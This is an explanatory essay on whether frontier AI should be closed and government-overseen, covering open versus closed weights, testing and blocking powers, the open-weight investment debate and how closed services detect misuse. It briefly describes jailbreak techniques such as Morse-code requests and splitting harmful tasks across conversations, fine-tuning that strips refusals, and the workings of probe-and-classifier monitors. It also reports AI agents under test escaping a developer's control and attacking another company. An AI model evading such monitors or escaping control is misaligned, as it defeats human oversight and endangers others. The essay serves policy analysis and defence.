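# Should Frontier AI Require Government Oversight and Accountable Developers?

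## Frontier models, open and closed release, and the forms oversight can take

Frontier AI governance is the set of public and private rules under which companies build and release the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas a narrow system might only play chess. Because newer models are more capable, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is.

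In the United States, the central dispute is whether frontier models should stay with a few identifiable developers, preferably American ones, who answer to a government. Open-source advocates reply that this would concentrate power, protect the companies already in the lead and provide less safety than its supporters claim. The first position combines three claims: that capable models should be tested, that their developers should keep them closed, and that those developers should be American. Someone who accepts only the first claim may want every frontier model tested but not care who owns it, and may be happy for a model to be published once it passes.

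### Weights and who holds them

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the weights, until the model produces the outputs its developer wants. The finished weights determine what the model does, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Producing them is expensive. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying them is cheap, since they are a file. (Laws and proposals often gauge the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The thresholds in this debate are typically 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.)

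With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its hosting partners run. Users send requests through an app or their own software and receive answers over the internet. The developer can screen and log requests, suspend accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. Sensitive data can then stay on site, no company can switch the service off, and nobody else can see what the user does with the model. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved, even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes its own.

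There are several arrangements between open and closed release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. GPT-5, for instance, is closed, but OpenAI lets customers adapt it through its service.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though people in this dispute often use them interchangeably. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Most downloadable AI models come without the training code or the training data, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without them. Meta's Llama models meet neither condition for open-source software, because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictions to the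 licence. One of the few large models that qualify as fully open is Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025.

Whether people can download a model's weights matters more for risk than the model's licence. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. Models with downloadable weights, called open-weight models, can be large and advanced. The largest as of July 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025.

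### Safeguards and the ways around them

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the service around the model, such as filters that scan questions and answers.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. People have jailbroken models by writing requests in Morse code and by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions across separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most known tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

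Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on extra data. People ordinarily use it for benign purposes, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or a minority language. It can also remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can try this without permission. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small changes that seemed harmless, and standard tests often missed the damage.

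Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which transfers some of the second model's abilities to the first. Because this doesn't require the second model's weights, others can copy some of a closed model's abilities through the service its developer sells.

Arguments about publishing weights also rely heavily on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is a sensible baseline, but it has a known flaw. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total danger grows.

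### The four severe risks

Most recent proposals focus on a few dangers that could kill many people or do damage that is hard to reverse. The *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and the automation of research.

The biological worry is that a model could coach a novice through laboratory work that used to need an expert. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out. It is still hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would stop such a person.

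Cyberattack is the risk with the most concrete evidence. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also describes how the model chained together several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers have patched these flaws, which illustrates the difficulty that defenders want the same ability attackers do.

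Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas. A small-scale example occurred five months later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face. This failure of containment fell well short of the permanent loss of control described above, but it happened at a leading developer and reached another company's systems.

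The fourth risk, automated research, could worsen the other three. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, dangerous abilities may arrive faster than anyone can test for them. AI systems already do some of this work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produced most of the code at the big AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write one sensible line.

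### Five degrees of government involvement

Proposals that sound alike can give a government very different powers. The mildest form of oversight is the voluntary commitment. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration that they would conduct internal and external security testing of their products before release. By June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also made voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. A company that abandons such a commitment may embarrass itself, but the commitment alone gives no agency the power to stop it.

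Mandatory disclosure is one step up. The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses severe risks and decides on release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts safety frameworks, their publication and risk assessment among four measures that recur in American state bills and in foreign rules. A pure disclosure law punishes developers for publishing nothing or publishing something false, but not for danger as such, so a developer that published an honest, alarming assessment would have complied.

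Under mandatory outside evaluation, an independent evaluator with no financial stake in the developer tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Anthropic's proposal would give the evaluator the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models. The evaluator would say in a published review whether it disagrees with the developer's key claims, but it could not stop a release.

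A power to block is the legal authority to prevent, limit or reverse the release of a model. The developer may go ahead unless the government steps in. The remedies Anthropic sets out are fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One variant would require the agency to go to court for each of these. A government may also find a power to block in laws written for other purposes. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

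Under a licence, release is unlawful until the government approves it. American law treats new airliners and new medicines this way. Amodei invokes aviation when he argues for binding rules, but the comparison suggests something stricter than the framework from his company, Anthropic, which does not make developers wait for approval. One of the framework's suggested limits on the agency would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluation that found a significant danger of catastrophe.

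An agency can order a closed model off the market and expect the order to work. Once a model's weights are public, the order still binds the developer but doesn't remove the copies other people already have, so any block has to come before release.

All of this concerns oversight, a public body's power to inspect, test, correct or stop a developer's work. Developer accountability is the duty of an identifiable developer to explain its conduct and bear the consequences. Either can exist without the other. A court that awards damages after a disaster holds the developer to account even if no official ever inspected the model, and an agency might send inspectors every month to a company that pays nothing for the harm it causes. Anthropic's framework includes both, pairing an agency that could halt releases with a named corporate officer for each safety framework and penalties that grow with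 global revenue. Accountability also becomes harder to assign after a model's weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is unclear who should answer for the harm if a stranger modifies a downloaded model and does harm with it.

### From the 2023 order to the turn towards testing

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first serious federal attempt to examine frontier AI development. Among other things, it led to a scheme under which the Commerce Department would collect the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a powerful model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a new order that month described the earlier policy as an obstacle to American leadership. According to Just Security, the administration had discarded tools for finding the kind of risk it was reacting to by mid-2026.

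California had meanwhile tried to go further with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, if the developer did business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training such a model and, before deploying it, submit a statement that they had taken reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would also have required them to be able to shut a model down, undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, and protect whistleblowers. Developers would not have needed official approval to release a model, so the bill would not have created a licensing system.

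The arguments over SB 1047 have hardly changed since. Critics said the bill would consolidate power in the largest companies at the expense of smaller ones. Supporters answered that its thresholds exempted all but the largest companies, and OpenAI opposed the bill even though the critics' argument implied it would benefit. Open-source developers objected to the shutdown requirement because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators narrowed it. Researchers were also divided. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it.

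The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

Legislators then passed more modest laws. California enacted SB 53, a disclosure law, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Anthropic supported both. Amodei has argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. In his view, disclosure would provide the evidence for better-targeted laws later. Even this approach met federal resistance. In December 2025 Trump signed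 an order directing agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy and challenge them in court.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix the vulnerabilities before similar models spread. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate from that point, most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

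By June, Amodei was arguing that the evidence now existed and that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models. That month, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release. In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) included independent evaluation in its full title. That same month, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely.

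## The argument for a few accountable American developers

People who want frontier AI in the hands of a few accountable American companies seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Some AI models can enable mass harm.
2. A developer that keeps the weights can refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and withdraw the model.
3. Nobody can recall weights after a developer has published them.
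4. American authorities can inspect and punish a known company that falls under American law.
5. A government can correct decisions that commercial incentives distort.
6. A rival state's lead in AI would be worse than an American lead.

Some of these are facts, some are forecasts and one is largely a value judgement, so they don't all deserve the same confidence.

### Facts, forecasts and a value judgement

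The argument's safest premise is that nobody can recall published weights, because files can be copied. This applies even to limited sharing. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023).

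The claim that some models can enable mass harm is partly fact and partly forecast. Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model can find serious software flaws in bulk. People disagree about how much damage would follow if anyone could download such a model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, guesses in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it would be relatively minor, though he concedes that public evidence on cyber capabilities is thin and expects later models to be much more dangerous. The claim is still a forecast for biology and loss of control. Amodei himself writes only that biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come soon after.

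In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret the release of Kimi K3's weights at about 10%, and the chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2%. These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate why the argument is hard to settle by watching what happens. At those odds, a release would usually turn out fine even if the risk had not been worth taking.

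A developer that keeps its weights private has powers it would lose by publishing them. At least one of them, withdrawing a model, has been tested in practice. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were offline for nearly three weeks after the Commerce Department invoked export controls against the company in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. But having these powers doesn't ensure that a developer will use them well, and a careless one may screen badly, monitor nothing or lose the weights to a thief.

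The premise about inspection and punishment is also true, but only to a point. American courts can reach a company with offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States. Moonshot is much harder to reach. It did not submit Kimi K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review, and Mowshowitz expects that neither California nor the European Union will in practice make it comply with their frontier AI rules. But jurisdiction is of limited use without rules to enforce, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out in July 2026 that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. The premise also favours any developer within a competent government's reach, not just American ones, since French authorities can reach a French developer just as well.

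Commercial pressure plainly shapes AI companies' decisions, but the claim that a government can correct the resulting distortions is much less well supported. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If every company reasons that way, none of them slows down, even if all would prefer to. An outside authority could in principle solve this by binding them all at once.

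Any claim that a real government would oversee frontier AI well is a prediction about how institutions will behave. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly found, with its own voluntary safety policy, that a fixed list of requirements can easily lead a company to put 95% of its compliance effort into things that turn out to matter little, while leaving out some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite its policy when this happens, but amending a statute is harder. Amodei doesn't want to trust either companies or governments completely, so he argues for checks on both.

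The premise about a rival state combines a forecast with a value judgement. The forecast is that AI will become the main source of military and economic power. Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, it matters enormously who is ahead, but who ought to be ahead depends on which government's power one fears least, and a reader in India or Brazil may not give the same answer as the US government. Amodei himself wants a coalition of democracies, not just American leadership. Its members would share chips, coordinate their rules and eventually admit countries that are less like them, ideally the whole world.

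### Three conclusions that come apart

The premises support three conclusions, and each of them needs a different selection.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test all capable models | Some models can enable mass harm; a government can correct distorted decisions; authorities can reach the developer | Tests that find the danger |
| Keep the most capable models closed | Some models can enable mass harm; a developer that keeps the weights retains control; nobody can recall published weights | A judgement that the harm avoided outweighs the benefits lost |
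| Keep leadership American | A rival state's lead would be worse | Policies that preserve the lead at a tolerable cost |

Someone can therefore support testing and reject the rest of the argument. On that view, a developer should test a model carefully before publishing its weights, because they cannot be recalled afterwards. If the model passes, the developer may publish the weights, wherever the company is based. The impossibility of recall supports keeping weights closed permanently only if one also believes that no test could be good enough, or that the model is too dangerous for anyone to hold unsupervised.

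Closure and American leadership are just as separable. A Chinese company could meet every requirement in the argument for closure by keeping its weights private, screening its users and cooperating with inspectors, while an American company that published a dangerous model would meet none of them. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued in 2024 for American leadership through openness, writing that the United States would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI if it wanted to set the global standard.

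None of the six premises implies that there should be only a few developers. There are few at the frontier mainly because training costs so much. Anyone who wants the number to stay small needs another argument, perhaps that an agency can watch five companies more closely than five hundred. They would also have to overcome the worry about concentrated power.

### The argument in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues made an earlier, academic version of the case in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, though not all endorsed every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* bases its case for regulation on three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users discover better ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools.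 Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model they have deployed. Capabilities also spread quickly, through publication, theft or imitation.

They collected examples for the last of these. An outside group needed about two years to reproduce and publish something comparable to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by distillation, fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. The result did not match ChatGPT, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote, so the example is better evidence that a model can be imitated cheaply than that it can be fully reproduced.

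The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed more tentative remedies than later arguments about it might suggest. It called for safety standards, more information for regulators and some way of enforcing compliance. It discussed licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them, but considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities and potentially excessive for the models of that time. It said open release "can be an important public good", but suggested holding frontier models back from open release until someone could show it was safe, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the manufacturer has issued a patch. It also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and proposed subsidies to help smaller organisations with the cost of compliance.

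None of the three problems is about which country is ahead. Adversary governments come up because they, like criminals, might obtain a dangerous model and would be beyond a regulator's reach. The case for an American lead must therefore rest on other grounds, and it became much more prominent in 2026, as Chinese companies published models close to the frontier.

### Who holds which version in 2026

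In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argues for mandatory testing of frontier models and a power to block them. He reasons that, for now, they are most like cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

The comparison with aviation works well for testing but doesn't support the other two conclusions. Aviation regulators check whether an aircraft is safe, and European manufacturers sell aircraft in America. The comparison is weakest after release, because airlines can ground a faulty type of aircraft within hours, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

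Amodei also says the comparison would stop being apt if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". He thinks this may happen, perhaps relatively soon, and that stricter measures might then be needed. He gives severe biological risk as an example, because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders. He doesn't say what the measures would be, and argues against writing them yet. It is hard to imagine anyone publishing a system that resembled nuclear material, so his position on closed models may depend on how soon he expects such systems to exist.

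He was more explicit in a post for Anthropic on 27 July, which responded to the open letter from Nvidia and others. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He then distinguished two fears that people in the wider debate tend to conflate.

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or carry out extreme repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open. The most dangerous one might be a model that developers train in secret and give only to China's army and security services. To prevent this, he proposes restricting chip sales and cracking down on large-scale distillation.

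His secondary fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk, wherever they come from. But forbidding American businesses to use them would achieve nothing, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. To be effective, the testing would have to be global and include China, which he thinks may be possible because China does not want AI-made biological weapons to spread either.

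In the post, he also disputes the open letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He again uses biology as a counterexample. A capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. He wants testing to settle such questions.

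This is a reasonable position, but the same tests may affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer whose model gives dangerous answers can add filters, check customers' identities and test the whole service again. An open-weight developer can't rely on these safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. If the test measures whether people can get dangerous help in practice, the most capable open models may keep failing while equally capable closed ones pass. The rule would then exclude open-weight models from the frontier without explicitly banning them. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open-weight models safer, and the rule's effect on open models depends a good deal on whether such methods work.

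OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but the specific OpenAI warning in the article was about distillation. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness", and that open source was part of wider access to AI within a national framework that the company had not spelled out. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI was not among the open letter's first signatories on 24 July. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline.

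A company can consistently believe that some open models are dangerous and oppose premature restrictions on the whole category. Still, the signature makes it difficult to count OpenAI as a supporter of closure. OpenAI has also asked for weaker testing rules than Anthropic has. Axios reports that Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and allowed the state attorney general to sue, and that OpenAI endorsed a later version with neither provision.

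Lambert, in Interconnects, wants American companies to make the best models. He thinks it safest if the very best ones are available only through a controlled service for several months before similar open-weight models appear, because the delay gives people time to strengthen their defences. In his view, this delay arises naturally because open developers run slightly behind. But he opposes bans, which he expects to fail against bad actors and to leave everyone else wrongly believing the problem is solved.

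### Do open weights discourage investment?

Ball has added an economic argument that doesn't depend on any model being dangerous. In a post of 17 July 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending such as on chips and data centres. He was talking about investment in the next frontier model, but many readers took him to mean that open models slow the spread of AI, which would be plainly wrong.

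A frontier developer spends heavily on a model before it brings in any money. In a June essay that Willison (2026) excerpts, Ball explains that developers recover their costs in the few months after broad release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. A free model that is nearly as good shortens that period. Lambert accepts this and adds that investors who foresee thinner margins will value the company at less, so it raises less money for its next model. If private companies can't recover the cost of frontier training, Ball expects the state to end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism". He recalls that, while he was in government, people lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

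In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, Kristian Stout (2026) replies that a cheap commodity is not communism. Private companies have long supplied free software. Linux does much of what Windows and macOS do, and it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud-computing business, while profits moved to applications, data and distribution. Stout also argues, against Ball, that free substitutes are little threat if customers keep paying for the best models. If customers switch, they have decided that the best models aren't worth the premium, which is ordinary competition.

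Stout is persuasive about communism but less so about investment. The dilemma ignores the possibility that a frontier model is worth a great deal to society but its developer captures too little of that value to pay for the next one. Economists use the same reasoning to justify patents. Linux is not a close parallel either, because its contributors could improve it piece by piece, whereas a frontier developer must find hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run before it has anything to sell. Mowshowitz grants that companies often provide free infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but doubts that doing so would make financial sense at the current scale of AI spending.

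Stout has a better reply to those who call free Chinese models an unfair trade practice. A company that sells below cost to ruin its competitors normally plans to raise prices afterwards, and it is hard to see how Moonshot could do that when anyone can already copy its weights.

The evidence so far is mixed. Some customers were already looking for alternatives before Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes the head of one technology company calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". But Moonshot charged only modestly less for Kimi K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI charged for their Opus and Sol models, because anyone who serves a model that large has to pay for the computing. Investment has not collapsed either. Three months later, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic had commitments of roughly $800 billion for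 computing. Its growth did slow in the third quarter, when Kimi K3 came out, but one quarter of data is not enough to establish the cause.

Even if Ball is right, slower investment is a drawback only for people who want the frontier to move as fast as possible. Lambert thinks the slowdown would be good for society, because it would leave more time to deal with new capabilities and less power with a few companies. Anyone who fears, as Amodei does, that AI is advancing faster than governments can respond has some reason to agree. The economics also pose a problem for supporters of government review. In his June essay, Ball used the same cost-recovery argument against official delays, because each week spent waiting for permission reduces what a model earns. A long review, like a strong free competitor, shortens the few months in which a developer can profit from a model.

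### Who profits from the argument

Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial interest in this argument, because free models of similar quality take their customers or force down their prices. Rules that kept such models off the market would protect these companies' income. Axios says that closed-model developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has accused them of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was valued at $965 billion in May 2026. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Ball was writing as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, although he had made similar arguments before he joined the company. Supporters of open models have commercial interests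 too. Nvidia, which led the open letter, sells the chips on which those models run.

This interest matters most where outsiders have to take a developer's word, above all on how dangerous an unreleased model is, and has no bearing on whether anyone can recall a published file. Lambert observes that developers have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do and that their competitors have an incentive to exaggerate the risks. He wants evaluators who don't depend on the companies with the most at stake.

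Anthropic's opposition to a ban on Chinese open-weight models counts somewhat in its favour, because such a ban would probably have brought it customers. Its support for a testing rule is less clear evidence. Anthropic would have to pay for the tests and might fail them, but it would also lose some of its cheapest competitors if the most capable open models could never pass.

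## How a developer that keeps its model can limit and trace misuse

The case for closed models depends on their developers being able to refuse dangerous requests, notice misuse and act on it. Developers need several checks to do this, and they have different evidence at each one.

A user might ask a closed model to find a flaw in the software that runs a hospital's network and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The request would be worded much the same whether the hospital had hired the user to break in as a security test or the user was a criminal planning to lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom.

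### One request through a closed service

Before a request arrives, the developer knows a little about the user, such as an email address, a payment method and the apparent location of the connection, but this is weak evidence. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, an article for The Record, reports that the Russian operators whose accounts OpenAI closed in October 2026 had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around its ban on access from Russia. Checking a government ID works better, and both OpenAI and Anthropic do this for individuals who want riskier abilities. An open-weight developer loses almost all ability to screen users this way, because a registration requirement stops mattering once the weights leak, as LLaMA's did.

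The model itself may then refuse the request, because its developer trained it to. But it usually has access only to the current conversation, so it can't connect the request with another part of the same attack sent from a different account. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who asked for malware one step at a time after direct requests had failed. Trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with published weights, though further training can remove them.

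Anthropic and OpenAI also filter requests and replies with classifiers, smaller AI systems that can stop the model's answer. Anthropic has published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block on Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded, general-release version of its Mythos models. The classifiers should block help with ransomware for everyone, because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. They should also block exploit-writing, although honest testers do it every day, because the classifiers can't tell from the text who has permission. They should allow fixes for known bugs. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block too much, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it calls the harmless requests they block a "safety margin".

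When one of these classifiers flags a request, the service may pass it to a weaker model, so the hospital's tester might still get some help. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifier out.

If the request gets through, the developer still has a record of it, which helps it check claims that someone has beaten the safeguards. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported a researcher's claim to have done this with Fable 5. Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It then searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past its safeguards. Outsiders can't repeat that search, so they have to trust the company's account of it. The developer of a downloaded model may have nothing to search, since any records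 are on the user's own machine.

The records are also the main privacy drawback of a closed service. To catch a few attackers, the developer stores the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, including conversations about illnesses, lawsuits and unreleased products. Thieves could steal these records or courts could demand them. Developers can reduce the danger by deleting records quickly and letting staff read only what software has flagged. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. These measures help, but a developer that keeps less data can trace less misuse. They also don't help with classified or legally privileged documents that can't leave the premises. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says open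 weights remain important for such documents.

Investigators can use the records to compare accounts. In the hospital example, they might find that the same user had asked about six other hospitals that week, and that a second account with the same payment card had asked for help with a ransom note. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company traced a group of accounts to Rybar, a Russian network, and found that some of their text had appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no visible connection to Rybar. No single conversation would have revealed that. When people run a model on their own computers, nobody can make such comparisons.

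The developer can then suspend the accounts and warn others. OpenAI says it shares findings with other companies and the authorities. Publishing the findings can help too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced in August that the company had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* followed up and found that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of it. An open-weight developer has no accounts to suspend and, as Mishcon de Reya notes, can't limit how many requests a model answers on someone else's hardware.

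Finally, the developer can fix a weakness for every user at once. Before Fable 5 returned from its suspension in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked a reported workaround more than 99% of the time, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

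### Why most flagged users are innocent

Limiting and tracing misuse depends on picking a few malicious users out of a huge number of innocent ones, and even an accurate detector does that badly on its own. A hypothetical service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are malicious.

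This detector is reasonably good, since a malicious user is 950 times as likely to trigger it as an innocent one (95% divided by 0.1%). But there are about 100,000 innocent users for each malicious one, so the detector still flags about 105 innocent users for each malicious user it flags (100,000 divided by 950).

The result changes if reviewers then check the wider history of each flagged account. Suppose they confirm 90% of the malicious users and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones, and that a full investigation of the remaining accounts is just as accurate.

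| Stage | Malicious users remaining | Innocent users remaining | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| After investigation | about 77 | about 1 | 99% |

The detector makes the review practical. At ten minutes an account, reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to check the flagged users and about 1.7 million hours to check everyone. The review adds certainty, but 23 of the 100 malicious users now escape, compared with five after the detector alone. The table's figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that the stages make unrelated mistakes. A virologist whose questions trigger the detector may look suspicious to a reviewer for the same reasons.

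It makes sense to match the penalty to the evidence. Sending a request to a weaker model does little harm if the user is innocent, so a developer can do that as soon as a detector flags the request. The developer should review the case before closing an account, and investigate before calling the police.

In practice, classifiers usually scan single exchanges, so people who use a model a lot are more likely to be falsely flagged at some point. If each harmless exchange has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, someone who has 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

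*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to stop its model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As the model writes, a detector called a probe, which uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse exchanges itself. The classifier examines the question and answer together, because a coded answer can look harmless without the question that explains the code. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

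In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. Some of the exchanges the new system flagged presumably deserved refusal, so 0.05% is not its error rate. But if attackers are anywhere near as rare as in the example, most of the flagged exchanges did not deserve it. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million exchanges a day would still refuse 50,000.

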